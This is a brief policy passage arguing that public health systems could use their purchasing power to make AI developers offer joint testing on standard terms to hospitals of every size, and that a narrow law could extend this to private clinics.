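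Public purchasing looks like the most promising way for hospitals to get joint testing. A health system could refuse to buy a model unless the developer offered a joint test on standard terms, and its smallest hospitals would get the same terms as its largest. This could start before the EU's high-risk rules apply, and it would cover discharge assistants that those rules leave out. Private clinics and small companies outside such a system would still have little bargaining power. A narrow law requiring large developers to offer the same test at a reasonable price would help them more than another set of documents would.
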